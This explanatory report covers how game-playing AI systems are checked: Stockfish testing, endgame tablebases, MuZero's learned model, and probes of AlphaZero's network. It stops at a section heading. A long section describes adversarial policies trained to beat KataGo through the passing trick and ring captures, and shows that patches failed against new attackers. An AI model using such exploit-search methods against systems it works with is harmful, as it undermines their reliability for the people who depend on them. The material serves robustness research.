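Large improvements pass testing after relatively few games. The August 2020 change that limited the network to balanced positions passed after 3,168 games, with 560 wins and 400 losses, according to a commit message quoted in *Stockfish NNUE (Sergio 1817) vs Stockfish 060820 (Sergio 1817)*. Small improvements need far more games, and the result can depend on the thinking time. In February 2026 the developers doubled the size of one layer of the network. According to Stockfish's *Releases* (2026), the change failed the test at short time limits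 after 189,184 games, in which the new version won 14 more than it lost. At longer limits it passed after 37,902 games, with a gain of about 3 Elo, and the project adopted it. The larger layer takes longer to compute, so it probably helps only when the engine has enough time.

Few AI systems are tested this thoroughly, and the tests give good evidence that a new version is stronger on average than the old one at the tested time limits. But an engine can gain 3 Elo overall while playing worse in a rare kind of endgame. The two versions are also similar, so they may misjudge the same kind of position. When they do, neither exploits the other's mistake, and the games don't reveal it.

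### What can be checked exactly

A forced mate can be checked without any evaluation. If an engine reports mate in three, a reviewer can take its first move, try every legal reply, confirm that the engine has an answer to each, and continue until every branch ends in checkmate. With 30 replies at each of the defender's two turns, there are 900 final positions, which a short program can check using only the rules. The proof is the whole tree of replies. The line that an engine prints shows only one defence, but it is a useful start, and since version 17 Stockfish has continued the lines it prints for mates all the way to checkmate.

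An engine's failure to find a mate does not prove that none exists. *Chess AI* (2021) tested Leela on a famous composed puzzle with a forced mate, and Leela had not found it after 60 million positions. Of those positions, 92.5% followed a capture that doesn't win and 7.4% followed the winning check. The policy network had given the two moves priors of 15.8% and 7.4%, so it had not overlooked the right move. But the check's benefit appears only at the end of a long line that includes a sacrifice, and the value estimates favored other moves as long as the search had not reached the mate. *Impartial Games* (2022) describes another position in which Leela missed a forced win after more than a million positions, one that an alpha-beta program would typically find almost at once.

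For positions with few pieces, programmers have computed the outcome in advance. They list every legal position with, say, a king and queen against a king and rook, mark the checkmates, and work backwards. A position is won for the player to move if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. The remaining positions are draws. The resulting table is called an endgame tablebase. revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* announced the first free set covering every position with up to seven pieces. Stockfish has been able to consult Syzygy tablebases since version 6.

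If a tablebase also records the number of moves to mate, a checker can verify it entry by entry without trusting the program that built it. The checker confirms that each won position has a move to a position that is lost for the opponent and closer to mate, and that every move from a lost position leads to one that is won for the opponent and closer to mate. It also confirms that each drawn position has a move that keeps the draw and no move that wins. Without the distances to mate, two wrong entries could each be used to justify the other.

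### Leela against perfect play

Tablebases also let researchers count how often a neural engine is wrong, which they can't do for the middle of a game. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, ran Leela on every unique, non-trivial position in nine endgames with three or four pieces. They counted a mistake only when Leela's move turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. They compared a strong network with a weak one from early in training, each with its policy alone and with a tree search of 400 simulations. The mistake totals below cover the six four-piece endgames, which contain 20,633,233 positions.

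| Network | Policy alone | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2,061,880 (10.0%) | 171,936 (0.83%) |
| Strong | 47,581 (0.23%) | 714 (0.0035%) |

With the strong network, search cut the mistakes from about one position in 430 to one in 29,000. In the three-piece endgames, it eliminated the last five mistakes. But the weak network with search still made more mistakes than the strong network without search, so a search this short can't make up for a poor network. Mistakes were also more common in situations that are rare in the table. Only 3.4% of the positions with queen against rook are draws, and in those draws the strong network alone erred about 2% of the time.

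The individual failures show why 714 mistakes remained. In one position, two king moves win and a third only draws, but the value network rated the drawing move at 0.91 and the better-rated winning move at 0.85. The search didn't switch to a winning move until about 12,000 simulations. In another position, the network's policy ranked the winning move higher, but the search moved away from it because the value network rated the drawing move slightly higher. Leela returned to the winning move at about 2,700 simulations. Search corrects the policy by relying on the value network, so an error in the value network can override a good suggestion from the policy.

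Sadmine and colleagues later included Stockfish 15.1 and some five-piece endgames. Without search, Stockfish erred in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, compared with 1.32% and 1.07% for Leela. Searching 400 positions sharply reduced both engines' mistakes in the four sets of positions where the researchers tried it. We can learn little from these figures about Stockfish at full strength, because the researchers used its 2,850-Elo setting, which deliberately weakens its play. Stockfish can also examine over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware, far more than the 400 it searched here.

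Researchers can test positions with more than seven pieces for consistency even though nobody knows the right answers. If a player has only one legal move, the evaluation should be the same before and after it, and a mirror image of a board without castling rights should get the same score as the original. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) applied such tests to Leela, using 400,000 positions from a game database and 200,000 generated ones, and found equivalent boards with opposing valuations. At least one score in such a pair must be wrong, though the test doesn't show which. Later Stockfish networks always pass the mirror test because the code that prepares their inputs turns a position and its left-right mirror image into the same numbers. A programmer can confirm this for every position by reading that code, without examining the weights.

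### What Stockfish traded

When Stockfish dropped its hand-written evaluation, developers could no longer see the reasons behind a score or change one judgement without disturbing the rest. Stockfish can still estimate what a piece contributes by taking it off the board and evaluating again, but the result applies only to that position and doesn't provide a general rule that a person could edit. To change how the network values bishop pairs, developers have to alter the training data or the inputs, retrain the network, and use test games to see what else has changed.

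Stockfish has never had a way to check whether its ordinary scores are right, with either the hand-written evaluation or the network. Errors in the hand-written code were easy to read, but the project estimated that they made the engine 250 Elo weaker. The exact checks on mates and small endgames use the rules of chess, so they work equally well with either evaluation. The network is more accurate about who is winning, but people have less information about why than they had in 2019.

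## Planning with learned rules: MuZero

Every exact check on a chess engine's play, from confirming a mate to building an endgame table, uses the rules of chess. AlphaZero's search uses them too. In DeepMind's MuZero, a neural network that predicts the consequences of each move replaces the rules inside the search. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues explained in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019; published in Nature in 2020) that tree search had depended on a perfect simulator, which robotics, industrial control and many other practical problems lack. David Silver, who also led the work on AlphaGo, said of the real world in the BBC's *DeepMind's AI agent MuZero could turbocharge YouTube* that "no-one gives us a rulebook for how it works".

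### Three learned functions

MuZero's model consists of three neural networks that learn together. The representation function h turns recent observations of the game into a block of numbers, the hidden state. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a move, and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward, such as points in a video game. The prediction function f takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities p and a value v, as AlphaZero's network does for a real position. In symbols,

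s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

where o stands for the observations, a for a move and k for the number of imagined moves so far. In Go the observations are the last eight board positions. In chess they are the last hundred, because some draws depend on what happened many moves earlier.

The search runs h once, on the real position, and then grows a tree with nearly the same selection rule as AlphaZero. To add a node, it calls g for the new hidden state and f for that state's probabilities and value. It stores the results so later simulations can reuse them. The search does not use the board after the first step. In chess, each hidden state is a grid of 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 numbers between 0 and 1.

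### What the training compares

Suppose training picks the position before move 30 of a finished game. The representation function encodes it, and the dynamics function applies the next five moves of that game one after another, without seeing the board again. This produces six hidden states, counting the starting one, and training adjusts all three networks to reduce the loss

l = Σ [ lʳ(u, rᵏ) + lᵛ(z, vᵏ) + lᵖ(π, pᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖²

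summed over k from 0 to 5. The first term compares the predicted reward with the real reward u, and the researchers leave it out for board games. The other terms are those of AlphaGo Zero's loss, with the game's result z and the search's visit shares π as targets. In Atari games, z instead adds up ten steps of real rewards and then uses the search's own estimate of what follows.

MuZero's loss doesn't compare hidden states with real board positions. The researchers left this comparison out deliberately so that the network could ignore details that don't affect the choice of move. Other researchers call such a model value-equivalent, meaning that planning with it should give the right values even if its states look nothing like the real ones. The training sequences also contain only legal moves, so the dynamics function is never trained on what an illegal move should do.

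### Which rules remain

| Job | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the choice of move in the real position | Rules | Rules |
| Work out the position after an imagined move | Rules | Dynamics function |
| Exclude illegal moves deeper in the tree | Rules | Nothing; the policy learns to give them low probabilities |
| Recognise and score the end of a game in the tree | Rules | Nothing; the search carries on and uses the predicted value |

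MuZero can't play an illegal move, because the program removes illegal moves at the top of the search tree. The program also uses the rules to run the real games and determine who won, and training depends on those results. DeepMind's programmers chose a board-shaped input and described each chess move by the squares it connects. The claim that MuZero plays "without any knowledge of the game rules" is right about its planning beyond the first move, but too strong for the whole system.

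### A line that runs past checkmate

Suppose White has a king on g1 and a rook on e1, and Black has a king on g8, pawns on f7, g7 and h7, and a rook on a2. White can checkmate by moving the rook to e8. When AlphaZero's search tries this move, it applies the rules of chess, ends the line and scores it as a win. MuZero's search gets a new hidden state and a predicted value, say 0.97, and later simulations can continue past the checkmate. They might try the pawn move h7–h6, which often gives a king room to escape but is illegal here because it leaves the black king in check. The search can then have White's rook capture the king on g8, a move that doesn't exist in chess.

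A reviewer with a chessboard can play the first move and see that it is mate. The second move is illegal, and the hidden states after it don't correspond to any positions. MuZero's training treats a finished game as a state that never changes, so the network should keep predicting a win for White however long the line continues. Continuing past the mate usually does no harm. But MuZero's tree contains only a high value for the mate, not a proof of it, whereas AlphaZero's tree records an exact win.

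Ordinary lines are harder to review. Suppose MuZero's preferred line is twelve legal chess moves long. A reviewer can play the moves on a board to reach the real final position, but MuZero computes the value at the end of the line from a hidden state of 16,384 numbers, which may not match that position. For example, the dynamics function may have stopped representing a pawn correctly at the seventh move. A reviewer could check AlphaZero's value by giving the final position to the same network, which would return the same value. Doing this with MuZero produces a different hidden state, and if the two values differ, the search used the one from the dynamics function's hidden state.

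### How strong it is, and what more search adds

With 800 simulations per move for each side, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, despite using a smaller network (16 blocks of layers instead of 20). Schrittwieser and colleagues suggested that the hidden states carry useful computation from one move to the next, so each step deepens the analysis of the position.

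MuZero also played 57 Atari games, scored on a scale where random play gets 0% and a human tester 100%. Its median score was 2,041%, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier agent, which learned without any model of the game. MuZero did better than R2D2 in 42 games. A version that reused old games more heavily reached a median of 731% with 200 million frames of experience, compared with 431% for the best earlier agent with the same amount. Despite these high medians, MuZero failed completely at some games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to do a long series of things right before earning any points, it scored 0 and the human tester 4,753.

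Search helped much more in Go than in Atari games. MuZero had trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds, but when given up to 10 seconds per move, it kept pace with AlphaZero, which searched with the real rules. In Atari, the gains were small and stopped at about 100 simulations, and much longer searches made the scores slightly worse. The researchers thought the learned model was probably less accurate in Atari. The Go result is strong evidence that the model is good enough for choosing moves, even when the search goes many steps beyond the five used in training. But it measures only playing strength, and a program can play well even if many positions in its search tree are wrong.

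### How accurate the learned model is

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested the model separately from the rest of the system. They trained 30 agents on the pole-balancing game Cart Pole, 30 on the landing game Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For a given sequence of actions, they compared the total reward the model predicted with the total the real game gave.

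MuZero's predictions were nearly exact for the next step or so when the actions came from its own play. The error grew steadily with the length of the sequence, even within the five or ten steps that training had covered. He and colleagues then tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two games. The less likely MuZero was to choose a sequence, the worse its model predicted the outcome. Models from early in training were also inaccurate about the better play that the same agent learned later, and this was clear in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander.

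To test how well the learned model could support planning on its own, the researchers replaced the value network with random playouts inside the model and gave every action the same prior. In Cart Pole, this search worked to some extent but did far worse than the same search with the true rules. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely. With MuZero's own priors restored, search improved on the policy in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than search with the true rules did. In Breakout, it never beat the policy alone.

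These are small single-player games, and the experiment removed a component that MuZero normally relies on, so the failures are weak evidence about its strength in Go. They do show that the priors, which save time in both AlphaZero and MuZero, also keep MuZero's search near the kind of play on which its model is accurate.

This limits how far a reviewer can trust the tree to show what would have happened after a different move. If the program dismissed a move, its estimates for what follows are likely to be among its worst. In a board game, the reviewer can play the move and search again, as with AlphaGo, and MuZero then encodes the actual position. Where nobody has the rules, the reviewer can do this only by taking the action in the real environment.

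### Drawing the hidden states

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues added a fourth network, a decoder that learns to turn a hidden state back into a picture of the board or screen. They trained small versions of MuZero on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (a game of getting five stones in a row) and three Atari games. The decoder didn't weaken play. Over 200 games, the Go version with a decoder rated 1,089 Elo, compared with 1,000 for the version without one.

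The decoded boards were accurate for positions like those in recent training games and blurry for unfamiliar ones. Even familiar positions blurred after 20 imagined moves, but the decoded boards still followed the real game closely over long sequences, so the dynamics function had learned a good deal about how a move changes the board. The decoded Atari pictures were worse, and small moving objects, such as the ball in Breakout, often disappeared.

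The researchers then decoded a whole search tree for a Gomoku position. It included a stone placed on an occupied point and a line in which White completed five in a row after Black had already won. The decoded images at these impossible nodes were blurry, but the predicted values were more reliable and still favored Black after White's late "win". Over 500 games, the predicted value stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game. Impossible nodes made up a larger share of the tree near the end of a game and in larger trees.

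Guei and colleagues argued that MuZero plays well because averaging over many nodes cancels much of the error in individual values. Averaging reduced the error a lot in Go but made no difference in Pong, because the predicted values there were consistently off in the same direction. Playing strength partly fits this pattern. More simulations kept improving play in Go and Gomoku and changed nothing in Pong, where play was already near perfect. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, play got worse once searches ran to thousands of simulations. The averaging explanation is convincing for the board games, but a reviewer can't tell from the tree whether the errors in a given search share a bias.

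Decoding hidden states into pictures gives a reviewer back some of what MuZero removed. A blurry picture is a useful warning, but a sharp one is weaker evidence because it can still be wrong. With less weight in training, the decoder drew clear Go boards with misplaced stones around a ko, a situation in which the rules forbid an immediate recapture. The decoder is also learned, and training with it changes the system by pushing the hidden states to contain a picture. The original MuZero was trained without a decoder, so its hidden states may be harder to decode.

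Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, found a similar gap in three more recent systems, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, which also plan or learn with predicted hidden states. On three simple control tasks for which they had the exact simulator, they compared the hidden states each system predicted for a series of actions with the states it computed from what really happened. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards with very inaccurate predictions. When the systems learned from images in Cart Pole, the predictions of all three drifted from the truth within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds of simulated time.

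In a separate test, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider kept the state perfectly readable and added errors to the step that predicts the next state. A decoder still recovered each current state exactly, although the predictions and rewards got worse. So decoding the current board correctly is not evidence that the dynamics function predicts the next one correctly. Guei and colleagues avoided this problem by also decoding the predicted states and comparing them with the real game.

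### Compressing video

MuZero's best-known practical use is in video compression. An encoder for VP9, a format that YouTube uses widely, decides how much detail to keep in each frame by choosing a number from 0 to 255 called the quantisation parameter. A lower number gives a better picture but uses more bits. In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) trained MuZero to choose this number frame by frame, aiming for the best picture quality within a target bitrate (the amount of data per second). Using too many bits on a quiet opening leaves too few for a busy ending.

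The researchers trained MuZero to meet the target first and improve quality second. They compared each new attempt with a running average of its past attempts on the same video and target. If both met the target, the new attempt won if its quality was better. Otherwise, it won if it went over the target by less. They chose this method after trying to subtract a penalty for going over the target from the quality score, which was hard to tune because each video and target needs a different penalty.

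They compared the result with the standard controller in libvpx, the open-source VP9 software, on 3,062 five-second clips at nine targets each. The augmented version in the table also received a small reward for using fewer bits.

| Controller | File size at equal quality | Over the target | Over by more than 5% | Within 5% of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| libvpx | baseline | 64.00% | 6.13% | 71.34% |
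| MuZero | −4.72% | 20.34% | 2.04% | 84.14% |
| Augmented MuZero | −6.28% | 16.10% | 2.25% | 70.12% |

The sizes in the table are based on PSNR, a quality measure calculated from the average error per pixel. On VMAF, a measure designed to reflect what viewers notice, the augmented version saved only 1.88%. DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022) reported an average saving of 4% on a portion of YouTube's live traffic. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune (2022) that the system was in use on most YouTube videos.

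MuZero kept to the bitrate limit better than the hand-written controller, but it had learned the limit only through training, and its best version still exceeded it about one time in six. A service that needs a firm limit could measure each file and encode it again if it is too large.

The tested controller ran no search. During training MuZero ran 200 simulations for each frame, but tree search is slow, so for the evaluation the researchers used the number to which the policy gave the highest probability. A reviewer therefore has no search tree to read. The result is still easier to check than a Go move, because anyone with the original clip can measure the size and quality of the compressed one. The encoder remains explicit code, so a poor choice of number wastes bits or spoils the picture, but the file still plays.

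This application also showed a limit of training on rewards and values alone. Mandhane and colleagues also trained the network to predict other measurements of the encoding, and found these predictions crucial for learning dynamics that the search could use.

### Whether learned rules were worth it in board games

A learned model makes sense for video compression because, although the encoder is available, a search that used it directly would have to encode a frame for every simulation. In chess and Go, a short program gives the exact result of any move, so the only reason to replace it would be stronger play.

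That case is weak, because MuZero improved only slightly on AlphaZero in Go and not at all in chess and shogi. In *MiniZero*, Wu, Guei and colleagues (2023) trained both methods in one framework on 9×9 Go and Othello, and concluded that the better choice may depend on the game. If Schrittwieser and colleagues are right that hidden states help by carrying computation forward, a program could keep that advantage and still run the rules alongside the search to discard illegal moves and score finished games exactly. A reviewer could then check legality and proven wins again, but the values of unfinished positions would still come from hidden states that nobody can read.

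MuZero showed that one method could learn to plan in both Go and video games, whereas AlphaZero would have needed a simulator for each. But this favors MuZero only where the rules are missing. DeepMind seems to have made the same distinction in its later work. According to DeepMind's *AlphaZero and MuZero*, new versions of AlphaZero found faster algorithms for sorting and matrix multiplication, where a program can compute the effect of every step exactly.

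## Testing a searching player for weaknesses: the attacks on KataGo

The matches that rated AlphaZero, Stockfish and MuZero measured average play, mostly against programs built along similar lines. People who rely on a program may also want to know how it does in the worst case, against an opponent looking for its weak point. Game theorists measure this as exploitability, which is how much a player loses, compared with perfect play, to the best possible reply to its strategy. Researchers have computed it exactly for a form of poker with about 10^14 decision points, but Go is far too large. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) approximates it by training a program against a player whose behaviour stays fixed, which makes the attack an ordinary learning problem. The attacker's results give a lower bound on exploitability, so a successful attack proves a weakness,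 but a failed one may only mean that the attacker learned badly.

### Training an opponent against one program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. David Wu published KataGo in 2019, and it learns from self-play, as AlphaZero does. The team first set out a threat model, which specifies what the attacker can do. The attacker plays by the rules, so it can only place stones or pass. It can run KataGo's network on any position but cannot see the weights, which stay fixed while the attacker trains.

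In ordinary self-play, a program trains on both sides' moves. Wang and colleagues instead trained an adversary only on its own moves in games against a frozen copy of KataGo, the victim. The adversary's tree search chose moves in the usual way at its own turns, but at the victim's turns it drew moves from the victim's policy network. This let the adversary plan against the moves KataGo was likely to play rather than those it would have played itself.

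An adversary that starts with random weights loses every game to KataGo, so it has little to learn from. The team first trained it against an early, weak version of KataGo. Whenever the adversary's win rate passed a threshold, they switched to a stronger version or gave KataGo more search.

Training KataGo for longer would also produce a program that beats KataGo, but would reveal no particular flaw. The team therefore looked for an adversary that took little compute to train, and for a circle of results in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats strong humans, and weak humans beat the adversary. Elo ratings cannot represent such a circle because they give each player a single number.

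### The passing trick and the rule that stopped it

Amateurs easily beat the first adversary, but it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, which is about as strong as a top-100 European player. Training the adversary took 20.4 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics processor), or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

The adversary won by exploiting the end of the game. In Go, play ends after two passes in a row. Human players then agree on which stones are dead and remove them, but the Tromp-Taylor rules, the usual rules for computer Go, count every stone on the board as alive. The adversary took one corner and left a few weak stones inside KataGo's much larger area. KataGo passed before capturing them, the adversary passed too, and KataGo scored nothing for the area that still contained enemy stones.

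KataGo trained with modified rules under which it need not capture dead stones in its own territory. This applies only to stones that could not survive even if their owner moved repeatedly without an answer, and the stones in these games did not meet that condition. Some readers had thought KataGo's losses were a matter of scoring, and a commenter on *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs* had pointed to the modified rules.

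Wang and colleagues then added a handwritten rule that let KataGo pass only when every legal move left to it lay inside territory that the opponent could never take, even if KataGo passed forever. A program can test this condition exactly, without a neural network. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. The patch made KataGo slightly weaker. Without search, the patched version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original, a deficit of about 30 Elo points.

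The patch let the programmers control when KataGo passes, without retraining it. But its rule covers only passing, and the team ran the same attack again on the patched program.

### The ring

In Go, a connected group of stones stays on the board as long as at least one empty point touches it. The second adversary builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a chain of stones that closes into a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and fills the last empty points touching it. KataGo could save the ring at almost any time by capturing the small group in the middle, but it plays elsewhere until the adversary captures the whole ring.

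This adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train, which the team estimated was about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search, and 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. The team estimated that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans at that setting. Without the patch, KataGo lost 97.3% of its games.

Giving the unpatched KataGo more search helped, but slowly. The adversary, which used 600 visits throughout and lost to amateurs, still won 82% of games when KataGo used a million visits and 72% when it used ten million. Each figure comes from only 50 games, so the margin of error is more than ten points either way, but ten million visits clearly did not make KataGo safe. That much search also takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

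### Why search does not find the refutation

A search can correct the network only if it reaches positions that the network judges correctly. For most of a losing game, KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 99%, and that estimate often collapsed just one move before the capture. Nearly all the positions the search examines before then contain a ring, and the network misjudges them in the same direction, so averaging its estimates does not help.

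The search must therefore reach the capture, or come close to it. Suppose the adversary needs six more moves to close in on the ring, and the search gives the right move only a tenth of its simulations each time because the network rates it as pointless. Only one simulation in a million then follows the whole line. At 4,096 visits there will almost certainly be none, and at ten million there will be about ten, which would change the averages higher in the tree only slowly.

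An earlier version of the AlphaZero study, by Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), traced a similar failure in an actual search. Their opponent also won through the scoring at the end of the game. AlphaZero's network gave passing a very low prior, so the search ignored it until late in the game, then rated it 1.0, a certain win. In one case, more search lowered the value to 0.23, but by then passing had collected so many visits that AlphaZero passed anyway.

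The explanation for the ring is less certain. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the later KataGo work, one commenter suggested that the attacks push the collapse so far ahead that the network misses it and the search seldom looks there. The commenter also thought someone should study where the searches go wrong.

Self-play is unlikely to remove such a flaw by itself, because neither copy of the network knows how to attack a ring.

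### AlphaZero, other programs and human players

Timbers and colleagues tested two versions of AlphaZero that they had trained for Go, both using 800 simulations per move. The trained opponent won about 20% of its games against one version and 40% against the other. The less exploitable version was much weaker, winning only 23% of its games against the other, so a developer who compared them only by a match would have chosen the more exploitable one. When the opponent trained first against AlphaZero with one simulation and then with gradually more, its win rate rose to around 90%. Wang and colleagues read the same results as 90% without search and 65% with 800 simulations. On either reading, KataGo was not the only Go program that a trained opponent could exploit.

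In the 2020 chess experiments, researchers found a way to beat a network from early in AlphaZero's training, but not later ones. They suspected that the attacker failed against the later networks because it never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. The experiments therefore don't show whether the later networks had a weakness.

The KataGo adversary also won some games against programs it had never trained on, 6.1% against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team learned the ring strategy from the adversary's game records and used it, without a computer's help, to win over 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert won even after giving the bot nine free stones, a lead with which a professional would expect to beat anyone. The expert also used the strategy to beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each,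 and other players used it against ELF OpenGo, Sai and Tencent's closed program FineArt.

### Training the weakness away

An amateur can learn to defend a ring in minutes, but KataGo remained vulnerable even after training against the attack. From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the new network beat the original adversary in 94.1% of games even without search, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games against KataGo playing at 4,096 visits.

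Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence for another year and tried two of their own. In the first, a copy of KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the new copy, for nine rounds. In the second, the team trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo and the other programs used convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and Wu had suggested that this might explain why they misjudge large rings.

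The table gives the attackers' win rates, with the victim's visits per move.

| Defence | Known attack, before | Known attack, after | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule on passing | 99.9%, no search | 0%, no search | 95.7% at 4,096 |
| KataGo trained on ring positions to May 2023 | 97% at 4,096 | 0 of 50 games at 32 | 47% at 4,096 |
| KataGo trained on two further attacks, February to May 2024 | 65% at 4,096; 91% at 512 | 3% at 4,096; 0% at 512 | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 |
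| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 97% at 4,096 | Under 5% at 256 | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 |
| Vision transformer in place of convolutional network | 97% at 4,096 | 2.5% at 512 | 78% at 65,536 |

Every defence stopped, or nearly stopped, the attack it was designed for, but then failed against a newly trained attacker. The new attackers of 2024 took little computation to train. The one that beat KataGo's May 2024 network used 9% as much as that network, including all the earlier training it built on. Nearly all of them still won by capturing a ring of stones, in a slightly different shape. Human players find these shapes equally easy to handle, but the networks' training on one shape carried over poorly to the next.

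One new attack, against the December 2023 network, did not involve a ring of stones. KataGo gave away two stones and could not recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. It made this mistake even though the network receives an input marking the moves this rule forbids and the search applies the rule exactly. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but worked much less well when KataGo searched longer, perhaps because the mistake is punished sooner than in the ring attacks.

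The nine-round defence also weakened KataGo, since the original network won 66% of its games against the hardened one. The defence made attacks that use little computation harder. An adversary that trained with 5% of the victim's computation won 81% of games at 512 visits and only 4% at 4,096. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, which limited the number of rounds the team could run. The team thinks training against a much larger and more varied collection of attacks might still produce a robust program.

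Tseng and colleagues also proposed a standard. A program is "human-robust" if no person of ordinary skill, taking over some of its decisions at well-chosen moments, would consistently and intentionally do better. The standard does not require perfect play, which nobody can check in Go. All the defended programs failed this standard, since an amateur can refute these attacks virtually every time.

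### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

The update log of KataGo's public training run records stronger networks and new software through April 2026, when a larger network from outside contributors began generating training games. It lists no new measure against ring attacks, but the existing defence, which works through the starting positions of some training games, could continue without one.

The log's ratings don't show whether the newer networks are safer, because they come entirely from games between KataGo networks. The project warns that this may inflate the ratings slightly. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024 and belongs to a smaller series than the one the project introduced that month. The newer networks may resist attacks better, but several patched networks have failed, so there is little reason to assume that an untested one from the same kind of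 training is safe.

### How much the flaw matters

Wang and colleagues noted that, as far as they knew, nobody had exploited these weaknesses in the years when enthusiasts and professionals used KataGo daily. A player who reviews ordinary games with KataGo will rarely see a large ring of stones under attack, so its average strength is a good guide to how useful it is for review. One commenter on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* objected to the title because people had not found the winning strategy themselves. An algorithm had found it, using 7–14% as much computation as KataGo's training. Timbers and colleagues acknowledged that developers might reasonably give average results more weight where adversaries cannot probe a system.

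Restricting access protects less than this suggests. The attackers needed free access to KataGo's network to discover the ring, but the expert who copied the strategy needed only game records, and it then worked on a closed program that the attackers had never probed. Secrecy would protect a program only if other programs did not have the same weakness, and programs trained by similar methods seem to share this one. The rarity argument also assumes that opponents are not trying to produce the rare position, which is reasonable for a study partner but not where someone gains from making the system fail.

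## Reading what the game networks have learned

The attacks on KataGo showed that its network misjudges rings of stones, but neither the attacks nor a search tree can show what the network computes when it does so. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to study what happens inside a network, and many of them work on chess. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) gives two reasons for using chess: a program can list every legal move, and a strong engine can check a network's output in any position.

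### Probing for human concepts

Each layer of a network turns the numbers from the layer before into new numbers, called activations. In AlphaZero's chess network, each of 20 layers produces 16,384 activations, 256 for every square. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) tested whether familiar chess ideas could be recovered from these activations. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so it could not have copied the ideas from people.

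The team defined a concept as any rule that turns a position into a number. One rule gives 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. The team took others, such as king safety and mobility, from the hand-written evaluation in Stockfish 8, and wrote 116 of their own. They computed each concept for up to 100,000 positions from human games, ran the same positions through AlphaZero's network, and fitted a probe, which predicts the concept from a weighted sum of one layer's activations:

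c ≈ w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₆₃₈₄z₁₆₃₈₄ + b

The team chose each probe's weights w and constant b to make the squared error small, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe turns the sum into a probability. AlphaZero's own weights stayed fixed. The team then scored each probe on 30,000 other positions, on a scale where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than guessing.

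The probe has to be simple, because a more powerful one could learn to compute the concept on its own. The team also fitted probes to the raw board and to an untrained network. If these probes fail and the one on the trained network succeeds, training has made the concept easier to read from the activations.

Repeating this for every layer at many stages of training showed when and where each concept appeared. Many concepts were hard to predict until about 32,000 of the million training steps. After that, accuracy rose quickly over the network's first ten or so layers and then levelled off. The longer 2021 preprint of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* reports a score above 0.75 for predicting Stockfish's total evaluation from about 64,000 steps. The team also predicted AlphaZero's own value output from human concepts. Material began to matter at about 16,000 steps, and king safety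 and mobility at about 32,000. By 128,000 steps, the weights for each type of piece were close to the values beginners learn.

Before he saw these results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, read 100 games from each of three matches between successive versions of the network. He noticed that the version from 16,000 training steps misjudged material in complex exchanges, and that the later versions differed mainly in how well they evaluated king safety. His observations agree with the order in which the team found these concepts emerging in the network.

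Several human concepts about pawns were hard to predict from AlphaZero's network at any stage of training. Stockfish's score for threats became easier to predict and then harder again as AlphaZero improved. AlphaZero may have come to value threats differently from Stockfish, or its network may have stored them in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

In 12 of the positions where the probe was furthest from Stockfish's score, the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore a pending capture because its search plays out exchanges before scoring them. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the capture.

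### What a successful probe does not prove

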